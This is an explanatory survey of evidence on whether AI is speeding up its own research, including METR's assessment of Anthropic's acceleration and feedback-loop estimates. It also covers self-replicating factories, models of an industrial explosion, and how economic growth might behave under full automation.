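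People still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output, and people chose the research priorities and judged the results. In OpenAI's analysis, success rates generally rose between January and July, but the analysis relies on an AI classifier and covers only tasks with a known outcome. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

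### Faster code and new methods

Anthropic gives each new model the same task, which is to speed up a small AI model's training program as much as possible without causing it to fail its correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the gain depends on how much room for improvement the original program leaves, and that it does not represent a speed-up of real training.

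METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a harder test in which agents tried to speed up NanoGPT, a small training program that human contributors had already been optimising. Each 1 per cent of extra speed costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply than that, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run, so the exact plateau means little. The pattern still fits what Cunningham and Shetty call apple-picking, in which agents quickly find the easy improvements and gain little from further searching.

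Inventing a method is harder than tuning a program. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could find a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15 per cent of its performance gain, even though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of processor time. These are early results against one technique, and the agents might do better against another.

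In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. These cases show that agents can handle the engineering of a project and still fail at the research, though two cases are too few to establish a success rate.

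Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement directly. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is some evidence that the models' judgement is improving, but it doesn't show that Claude usually chooses better than a researcher, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly.

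In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) offer an explanation for this uneven record. They found that self-improvement works best where the result can be checked reliably, for example by a proof checker or a set of tests, and worst where a system has to assess itself. An agent can time its code to see whether it runs faster, but it has no comparable way to check whether a question is worth a year's work. Reliable checking may also be why Anthropic's agents far outperformed two human researchers on a safety problem for which people had supplied the question and the scoring rules. In nearly all the studies surveyed, systems improve against a fixed outside standard and people audit the results. Wen (2026), in another survey of the same name, concludes that some systems have improved the way they produce later improvements, in limited settings,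 but that no study has yet established reliable acceleration.

### Has AI made progress faster?

Better tools don't necessarily speed up AI research as a whole. Anthropic has set a threshold for the speed-up, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as AI accelerating the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that August, which was that AI had made its research significantly faster but, it believed, not twice as fast. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document that Anthropic published with the model in September, also reported no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

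Anthropic invited METR to examine the claim. METR spent 11 weeks conducting interviews and reviewing confidential research and scores from unreleased models, and published its report on 5 November 2026. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* gives METR's main estimate, that Anthropic's benchmark results had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The earlier period began in March 2024, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka modelleri kendi kendini daha hızlı eğitmeye başladı*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

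These figures roughly agree with Anthropic's. If AI supplied 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is below Anthropic's threshold of two. But METR's range for the whole speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times. At the top of that range, the same 80 per cent would mean that AI made progress 2.6 times as fast, well above the threshold. METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

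The report is the best outside evidence so far because METR saw data that other researchers can't get, but few of them can check the report. Rodriguez says that Anthropic cut from the public version most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR acknowledged that readers would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Salvaggio (2026) adds in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the report and was due to sell shares to the public later the same month. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, though METR thought none could explain why it had lasted.

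### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

AI can make research faster without making it keep accelerating. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, who works at METR, and eight co-authors estimate what self-sustaining acceleration would require. They follow an improvement around the loop and ask whether it comes back larger. The answer depends on three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent:

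- the return to research, or how much algorithmic efficiency rises in the long run with research effort (people, experiments and AI labour together);
- the effect of capability on research effort;
- the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability.

Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the three numbers multiply to more than 1. Any one of them can be small if the others are large enough.

The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. Each point stands for a fixed proportional step in capability. Across past models, the index rose by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubled, or 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. If better algorithms help as much as the equivalent amount of extra compute, the index also rises by 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of algorithmic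 efficiency.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

There is almost no evidence for the remaining number, the effect of capability on research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be. For 1 × 6.5 × x to exceed 1, x must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.154. Each extra point on the index would have to add about 15 per cent to research effort.

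They compare this with a rough estimate from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any more productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that it made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9 per cent a point. The product of the three elasticities is then 0.56, which means that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency eventually brings a further gain of only 0.56 per cent. (The 15 and 9 per cent are logarithmic. As ordinary compound rates, they are about 17 and 9.)

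To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold over those 16 points. According to TRT Haber, Anthropic's staff claimed gains of up to twelvefold in informal surveys, though METR did not treat the surveys as conclusive. Newer models have gained more points, so the required multiple is higher for them.

The figure of 9 per cent a point is based on a poll of 130 research staff, whose median answer was a fourfold gain. Anthropic itself thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2 to 4 per cent a point. The calculation also combines two different models: the staff were judging Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

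Faster staff also don't speed up research proportionally, because research needs computing too. If labour accounted for a third of research, a fourfold gain in labour productivity would raise total effort only about 1.6 times, or 3 per cent a point. But the average could understate the current effect if most of the gain is recent. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 points, each of those points would have added about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. According to the paper, the effect is probably growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

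The 15 per cent figure is no more certain, because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, while the estimates the paper cites for leading models range from 2.5-fold to tenfold. The table shows the result for four rates of efficiency growth, with research effort still tripling each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per index point | Is 9 per cent enough? |
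|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18 per cent | No |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15 per cent | No |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13 per cent | No |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7 per cent | Yes |

If the highest estimate is right, the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself. But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation also leaves out the revenue from better models, which would make acceleration easier by paying for more chips. But if recent algorithms show their full benefit only in ever larger training runs, better algorithms without more chips would achieve less than the calculation assumes.

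The paper concludes that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be strengthening. In a note for METR, two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Narrow and broad gains

The software loop only needs AI that is good at AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore separates narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. In its model, only narrow capabilities feed back into research. A laboratory could thus speed up its research greatly with little effect on the rest of the economy.

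Even if AI speeds up AI research, its broad capabilities accelerate only if better algorithms keep raising them fast enough. Suppose AI became superhuman at tuning training code, where it can test its work thousands of times a day. The same methods might do little to help it run a hospital ward, where good data are scarce and the results of a decision take weeks to appear. Each further gain in efficiency might then add less to broad capability, and AI could get better at tuning training code at an accelerating rate while its ability to do other useful work improved only steadily.

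Even the narrow loop could produce a short spurt of progress. If training depends on two algorithms that use equal amounts of computing, and AI makes one of them need almost none, the total only halves. Further progress then requires AI to improve the other one as well. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. For example, code that uses a chip at half its potential speed can become at most twice as fast. The largest gains should come on tasks whose results are easy to check, which is also where the laboratories have reported their most impressive results.

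Progress on a narrow task might spread to other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that, while working to raise a benchmark score, discovers an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples or keeps learning after its release. Such a discovery could quickly make AI better at many other tasks.

METR's 1.9-fold estimate covers tasks that are easy to measure, so it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of progress. Outside the laboratories, the effects have been small. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that the paper cites, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. AI may still have broad capabilities that firms have been slow to use.

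### Forecasts of full automation

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further in May 2026, giving a 60 per cent chance that some AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. Both companies are trying to bring about what they forecast, and their investors would profit from it. OpenAI met its earlier target of an automated intern by September 2026, though it defined the target and measured the result itself.

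Forecasters outside the companies have been more cautious, though they were asked about a different event. In August 2025 METR published a pilot study that asked experts and superforecasters (people who have predicted exceptionally well in the past) about effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of algorithms. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. They answered before the acceleration that METR later measured at Anthropic.

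In September 2026 more than twenty researchers published a paper on the pace of AI development. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported their view that, on some tentative extrapolations, AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

Anthropic's own figures give a similar date. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, and the length of task that AI can handle had been doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, it would double about seven more times by mid-2028, reaching about 1,500 hours, or nine months of full-time work. At the earlier pace of one doubling every seven months, it would double only four times, reaching about 190 hours, or five weeks.

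Models succeed half the time at these task lengths, which were measured on tasks with a definite goal. An automated researcher would also have to choose its goals and recognise when a result was wrong, the skills at which agents have done worst. The trend is also getting harder to check, because Mythos Preview could already handle tasks of at least 16 hours, which METR described as near the upper end of what it could measure without new tests.

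## Could machines that build and repair machines multiply without people?

An automated AI researcher would still depend on people to make and maintain its hardware. If machines took over that work, they could multiply physically without being limited by the number of people available to build them.

To copy a robot arm from raw materials, a system of machines would have to mine ore, refine it into metal, shape gears and housings, wind the motors, make the control chips, assemble the arm and inspect it. The system would also need power and the ability to make and repair every machine involved.

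Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and upkeep that a system of machines can supply without outside help. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, includes a design for a factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself. The study distinguished closure of matter, energy and information. A factory that people control remotely from Earth lacks closure of information, even if it makes all its own parts.

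If the factory can't make ball bearings, its designers can add a machine that does, but then the factory must also make that machine's parts. Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting on the same work, explain that the list of parts stops growing only if each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part to produce it. If the average is 0.5, a design with 1,000 parts grows to 1,000 + 500 + 250 + …, or 2,000 in all. If it is 0.9, the total is 10,000, and if it is 1 or more, the list never ends. World industry already meets this condition, since its machines all come from other machines, but it has people working throughout. Freitas and Zachary did not know how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

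### NASA's lunar factory

The study's starting package, or seed, would weigh 100 tons, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have delivered to the lunar surface. Robots would spend the first year unpacking it and paving a site 120 metres across with cast basalt. Mining robots would then dig up the surrounding soil. One section of the factory would extract the chemical elements, another would cast and cut parts, and a third would assemble and inspect them. Mobile robots would make repairs under a roof of solar cells. From then on the factory would make 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one complete copy.

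The team chose the 100 tons and the one year as trial values. Its estimates for the components added up to a seed weighing 63 to 146 tons and needing 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts of power. The team called the figures crude and the design a proof of principle.

Freitas and Zachary calculated that output could reach about a million tons a year after ten years and pass four billion after 18, roughly the industrial output of all humanity at the time of the study. They assumed that all existing factories work together on each new copy and that every finished part goes to work at once, which multiplies output by about 2.7 each year. If each factory built only its own copy, the number of factories would double each year after the first, and output after ten years would be 51,200 tons a year. After 18 years, the first estimate is about 300 times the second. These are working years, and Freitas and Zachary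 allowed two calendar years for each, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle through the lunar night, so ten working years would take twenty calendar years.

The study compared the materials the factory would need with those in lunar soil. A design limited to 18 chemical elements could reach full closure by processing 45 tons of soil for each ton of machinery. A design using the 84 elements in the study's estimate based on American industry would need almost 3,000 tons. Both designs could get past 90 per cent closure with 14 tons or less, so most of the soil would be needed only for the last few per cent. The study suggested importing that remainder as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

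A high closure percentage can mislead because it is measured by weight. A factory with 96 per cent closure might still be unable to make chips, and it would stop copying itself once its imported chips ran out. *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* treats the need for nearly 100 per cent closure as the most critical issue, and counts the tools for making the parts as well as the parts.

A machine industry could start by making only some of its own parts. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* proposes landing 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. People would operate it remotely at first, and it would gradually make more of its parts until it could make them all. In the paper's simple model, the industry ends this phase with anything from 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots to 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. The highest tonnage is about 250 times the lowest, so the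 model is better evidence that a gradual start is possible than of how large the industry would become.

### Copying against wear

A simple model shows what repair contributes. Suppose that machines spend a share s of their time making copies, that a machine working full time needs τ years per copy, and that a fraction δ of the machines fail beyond use each year. The stock then grows at the rate

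s/τ − δ

The table shows the result when machines spend half their time copying (s = 0.5).

| Years per copy (τ) | Yearly failure rate (δ) | Growth rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.30 | Doubles in 2.3 years |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | Doubles in 1.5 years |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.075 | Halves in 9.2 years |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.075 | Doubles in 9.2 years |

If copying is fast, repair that cuts the failure rate from 0.2 to 0.05 shortens the time the machines take to double in number by less than a year. Even machines that never failed would take 1.4 years to double. When copying takes four years, the machines need the same repair to multiply rather than die out.

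Repair takes time that machines could have used to copy themselves. In the first row, they could give up as much as 0.15 of their time to achieve the lower failure rate without slowing their growth. Inspection also matters, because faulty machines that nobody catches may build faulty copies. If a tenth of new machines are faulty and have to be scrapped, growth in the first row falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

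If one essential part comes from outside, and the supply is enough for N machines a year, the stock grows as before until the machines could use more than N parts a year. After that, they add N machines a year and lose δ times the stock, so the stock levels off at N/δ, where additions equal losses. With parts for 1,000 machines a year, it levels off at 5,000 machines if δ is 0.2 and at 20,000 if δ is 0.05. Salvaging the part from half of the failed machines would double either limit. If the outside supply grows, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, however quickly the machines could otherwise copy themselves.

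### Estimates of an industrial explosion

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published several works on what it calls an industrial explosion, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes it as a consequence of rapid AI progress. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) estimates a doubling time of roughly a year with full automation. A later and more detailed calculation by the physicist Damon Binder gives a similar figure.

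In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) assumes that machines replace every worker at no cost, so only factories, machines and infrastructure limit growth. Binder starts with official tables showing what each of 398 American industries buys from the others per dollar of output, and adds data on how much equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out. Binder then calculates the fastest rate at which these industries could grow together if all output went into growth. The calculation resembles the simple model above, but with many kinds of machine instead of one. If plants ran the same hours as American plants do today, the industries could double in size every 1.1 years.

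He then adds costs and delays. The table shows their effect when plants run around the clock except for necessary maintenance. Each row adds to the one above.

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers have to be built | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining takes twice the equipment, and fossil fuels need replacing | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
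| Equipment arrives a month late and buildings six months late | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Another part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows for cheaper, short-lived equipment and the best production methods in American records since 1947, and gives a central range of four to eight months. These rates apply to an economy already built for growth, in which machinery makes up about 16 times its present share of output. Binder expects the change from the present economy to take several years.

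The estimates assume that a robot body costs $30,000 and that the computing needed to match a human brain is near the middle of a published range. If both cost ten times as much, the doubling time at today's operating hours rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years. But the published range for computing spans a factor of 10,000, so a tenfold increase does not cover all of it.

Full automation is a much larger assumption. Binder accepts that current robots may lack dexterity and intelligence but thinks advanced AI would easily solve both problems. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (AI Frontiers), he argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, though he says current systems are not close to that level. His argument is stronger for a robot's control than for its body, because skilled control can't make up for every weakness of a poor hand or an overheating motor.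 Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

### Robots in 2026

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. They also made some 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners. Output of humanoids had been doubling every six months, but from almost nothing. Most humanoids can't do much useful work, and buyers want them mainly for research or marketing. Output of robotic arms, which do much of the work in car and electronics factories, had been doubling only every eight years.

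Fast growth in robot numbers doesn't show that robots are multiplying by themselves. Denain and Rivière consider how far ordinary managers and workers could expand production if robots suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 to create almost unlimited demand. They judge that factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Even the lower range would mean production doubling every eight or nine months from its 2025 level. Human industry can grow that fast when a new product draws on the steel, motors and electricity of a far larger economy, but in Binder's calculation the steelworks and power stations have to double too.

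Their estimates also show how a part bought from outside can limit production. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers, precision gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million of one essential type a year and each humanoid needs six, which caps production at 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry gets any. At that rate, the stock would level off at 2.5 million if a fifth of the robots wore out each year, or 10 million if a twentieth did, compared with the billions of people who do physical work.

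The supply of reducers will grow, because they are not especially hard to make. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think it could plausibly grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged. But more dexterous robots would each need more reducers. Tesla's current Optimus robot has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. Better software might reduce the need for such hands, since the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers.

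Production figures are little help in judging reliability, the δ of the simple model, because machines bought for research or display may never have to work through a whole year. Binder assumes that a robot works almost all 8,760 hours of the year at the pace of a person paid $30 an hour. It would then repay the cost of a $30,000 body in about six weeks. A robot that worked a quarter of those hours at half that pace would take about 11 months. It might still be a good investment, but only if it lasted well beyond its first year.

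Robots have helped to build robots for decades. Freitas and Zachary reported that in 1980 the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc announced a factory where robots would make other robots, supervised by 100 people. NASA's team proposed a stricter test, in which a robot would have to assemble a working copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy would have to do the same. Later robots would start from metal bars and sheets, and eventually from ore. Today's assembly lines do part of the first stage, while people set up the work and deal with faults. Agility's RoboFab, a humanoid robot factory, makes 150 to 500 robots a year and plans to employ 500 people when it reaches its target of 10,000 a year.

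Repair is harder to automate than assembly in one respect: an assembly robot repeats a planned sequence with known parts, whereas a repair robot has to find out what went wrong and may have to dismantle a machine that was not designed to be opened. Designing machines with modules that a robot can swap could make repair easier, but something would still have to repair or replace the modules. Denain and Rivière leave robots building robots out of their forecast because they expect this to matter only once many capable robots are in use.

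### Energy and minerals

Power stations take energy to build, and an economy can't grow faster than its energy supply can reproduce itself. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds that energy is the tightest constraint with current technology. If solar panels supplied an all-electric economy, the power sector would need about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, and the economy would take at least about 1.4 years to double. Fossil fuels allow faster growth at first, but building enough new capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

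His reply is to redesign the panels, because much of the material in a solar panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. A thin panel that lasted one year, together with storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, could take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. Including the factories and the time to build them, the power system could double in about 16 days. In the simple model, a one-year life means a failure rate of about 1. That would stop machines that took years to copy from multiplying, but it matters little if they double every few weeks.

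Nobody has built such a system, and it requires a type of solar cell, the perovskite tandem, that manufacturers do not yet produce at scale. In the same analysis, even free energy raises the maximum growth rate of an economy using current technology only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel then limit growth.

Minerals limit the eventual size of the system more than its early growth. Binder calculates that solar panels of his design would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 terawatts, five or six times present world power use. Seawater contains more iodine, though extracting it costs more, and he thinks engineers could design cells without caesium. Copper reserves would be enough for roughly 1,000 terawatts. Poorer ores require more digging, but he estimates that for metals this would lower the yearly growth rate by only about 0.02.

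Some of Forethought's readers have argued over whether biology limits how fast machines could multiply. One commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* objected to treating the growth rates of living things as an upper bound, since evolution may not have found the fastest design, just as the cheetah's speed doesn't limit how fast a robot could run. The fastest algae and bacteria that live on sunlight double every couple of hours. Binder points out that they can't generate electricity or carry energy over long distances, so they don't show that an industrial economy could grow as fast.

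### Chips, building time and permits

Chips are a harder case than gearboxes. Chipmakers need clean rooms and work in nanometres, whereas gearboxes can be made outside clean rooms to tolerances of micrometres. Binder concedes that chips, robots and vehicles, because of their long supply chains, could limit growth more than energy or bulk materials, and that their effect on growth is harder to calculate from first principles.

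If robots could make everything except chips, their numbers would follow the N/δ rule, with N set by the chip supply. How tightly chips would limit them depends on how much computing each robot needs. By the central estimate Binder uses, a server with eight AI processors could do the mental work of over a hundred people, so existing chip plants could support a very large workforce. If robots needed a hundred times more computing, the same server could do the mental work of little more than one person.

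Construction time slows growth less than one might expect. According to Denain and Rivière, a factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China when everything goes well, and two years or more in most Western countries. Materials go into a building gradually, so the average delay is about half the construction time. Binder calculates that if every structure took four years to build, for an average delay of two years, the maximum growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.49 per year, and the economy would still double every 1.4 years.

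Permits can also cause delays that faster machines don't shorten. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its final trial results, possibly because the rules require 15 days' public notice. According to Forethought's summary of the Binder interview, roughly annual doubling is possible even under heavy regulation. That is plausible if regulation only adds delay, but a fixed limit on new sites or power connections would act like a part that comes from outside, and the stock of machines would level off.

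Binder doubts that countries would keep such limits, since competitors could overtake them. In his example, two countries start with equal production, and each economy can grow at a rate of 0.8. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first produces about twice as much as the second after two years. If both accepted a limit, neither would be at this disadvantage, but each would need to know that the other was keeping to it.

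## Would the whole economy grow explosively?

Besides machines, an economy produces meals, court rulings, hospital care and much else. Even if the number of robots doubled every year, total output would grow that fast only if robots could produce most of what people pay for. In this literature, growth is commonly called explosive when world output grows by about 30 per cent a year or more, doubling in less than three years. At 2 per cent, roughly the long-run growth rate of American income per person, doubling takes 35 years.

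### When output can buy workers

A country can invest part of its output in more tools, but it can't buy more workers to use them. Suppose capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) earns a third of national income and labour earns the rest. In the standard model, doubling the capital then raises output by only about 26 per cent, because the number of workers stays the same. Once machines can also do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines doubles output, which leaves twice as much to reinvest.

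Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the models that economists have built of this change. In the extreme case, where a machine can replace a worker at any task, output is

Y = AK + BL

Here K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and B is what each worker produces. A is what each machine produces in a year. That output can be more machines, so A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. As K grows, the workers' part of output becomes negligible. If people reinvest a share s of output and a share d of the machines wears out each year, the economy's annual growth rate approaches sA − d. With A at 1, s at 0.3 and d at 0.1, that rate is 20 per cent, even without new inventions.

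That growth is fast, but its rate is constant. If inventors also raise A by 2 per cent a year, the growth rate increases from 20 per cent at the start to 50 per cent after 35 years, when A has doubled. Output is still finite at every date. Only a stronger feedback, in which higher output also speeds up invention, can produce a singularity.

People might consume the gains instead of reinvesting them. Trammell and Korinek show that under the usual assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving can't fall quickly enough to stop the acceleration if A keeps rising.

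Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* described an economy of this kind in 2001. In a simplified model that Trammell and Korinek base partly on his work, firms can already build a machine that does everything a worker does, but it costs too much. Ordinary growth raises wages while the price of the machine stays the same, so eventually the machine becomes cheaper than hiring a worker. If capital earns a third of income, this happens when the equipment per worker is worth half as much as the machine that would replace the worker. A $300,000 robot worker would become profitable once each human worker had $150,000 of equipment. Full automation therefore doesn't require robots to get cheaper, although cheaper robots would bring it much sooner.

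Hanson also included land, which nobody can manufacture. If land and other natural resources keep earning a fixed share of income, they hold long-run growth to a constant rate, equal to the rate of technological progress divided by that share. With progress at 1 per cent a year and a resource share of 5 per cent, the economy grows by 20 per cent a year. If people still had to do the work, the same progress would produce growth of about 1.5 per cent.

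The 20 per cent figure depends heavily on resources' share of income. If that share were 10 per cent, growth would be 10 per cent a year, and if it were 20 per cent, growth would be 5 per cent. According to Trammell and Korinek, the share is now below 5 per cent and is not clearly rising. They also note that people use energy at less than a five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth. But today's share is measured in an economy that grows slowly. If machines multiplied a thousandfold and nothing could replace the scarce resources they needed, the share would rise and growth would slow.

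Machines might also learn to build machines without learning to provide what people want to buy. In that kind of industrial explosion, the stock of robots and factories would grow rapidly, but consumption would grow slowly because it would still depend on human nurses, teachers and cooks.

### Automating production, research or both

In the examples above, machines take over production. Automating research, which AI companies are trying to do, has different effects. The table lists the main cases in Trammell and Korinek's review, where λ measures the returns to extra researchers and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

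| What machines take over | Further assumption | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Machines never improve | Fast and steady |
| Production | Machines improve at a constant rate | Keeps accelerating, but output stays finite at every date |
| Production | As above, with resources earning a fixed share of income | Fast and steady |
| Research | λ smaller than β | Somewhat faster, but still dependent on population growth |
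| Research | λ greater than β | Infinite at a finite date |
| Both | Resources are not a hard limit | Infinite at a finite date in almost every version |

For AI research, several estimates of λ/β are above 1. For the American economy as a whole, Trammell and Korinek cite Bloom and co-authors' estimate of only about one third. At that value, automating research alone would raise long-run growth in output per person from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, or from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year if the population grows at 1 per cent.

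The transition could still be fast. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world. This capacity had been doubling about every ten months. A large rise in research effort could therefore bring forward decades of ordinary progress, including the robots needed to automate production. That automation could produce explosive growth even if automated research can't do so by itself.

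In some models, automating research adds little or nothing to growth. Experiments may have to be done one after another, so a million researchers would be hardly faster than a thousand. Automation may also reduce the incentive to do research. A firm pays for research because it expects to sell the result until a rival brings out something better. If AI helps the rival do that sooner, the research may no longer be worth paying for. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, includes a model in which partly automating research slows growth for this reason. Governments could pay for the research instead, so this obstacle is easier to remove than a shortage of time or materials.

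### Tasks that stay scarce

The models of explosive growth assume that machines can do nearly everything. Suppose instead that they can do only half of it. Divide the economy into two groups of tasks that each take half of all spending, and let x and y be their outputs compared with today's. If the elasticity of substitution between the groups is 0.5, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for the other, total output is

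Y = 1 / (0.5/x + 0.5/y)

When x and y are both 1, Y is 1. If machines raise x to 10 and y stays at 1, Y is about 1.8. If x becomes infinite, the first term disappears and Y is 1/0.5, or 2, so unlimited output in half of the economy only doubles the total.

The result depends heavily on the elasticity and on the share of spending that machines take over. The table shows the most that total output can rise if the remaining tasks don't improve.

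| Elasticity of substitution | Unlimited output in half of spending | Unlimited output in nine-tenths of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

Workers can also change jobs. If everyone who did the automated half of the work moved to the other half and did it equally well, y would double and total output would rise fourfold instead of twofold. If machines did nine-tenths of the tasks, the same move would raise output a hundredfold instead of tenfold. Few lawyers could retrain quickly as electricians, so actual gains would probably lie between the lower and higher figures for many years.

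In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) calls the tasks still left to people weak links. He accepts that machines may eventually do every task a person can and that growth could then accelerate, but he expects weak links to slow the acceleration. A desktop computer has about 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones argues that growth can accelerate only once machines take over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains.

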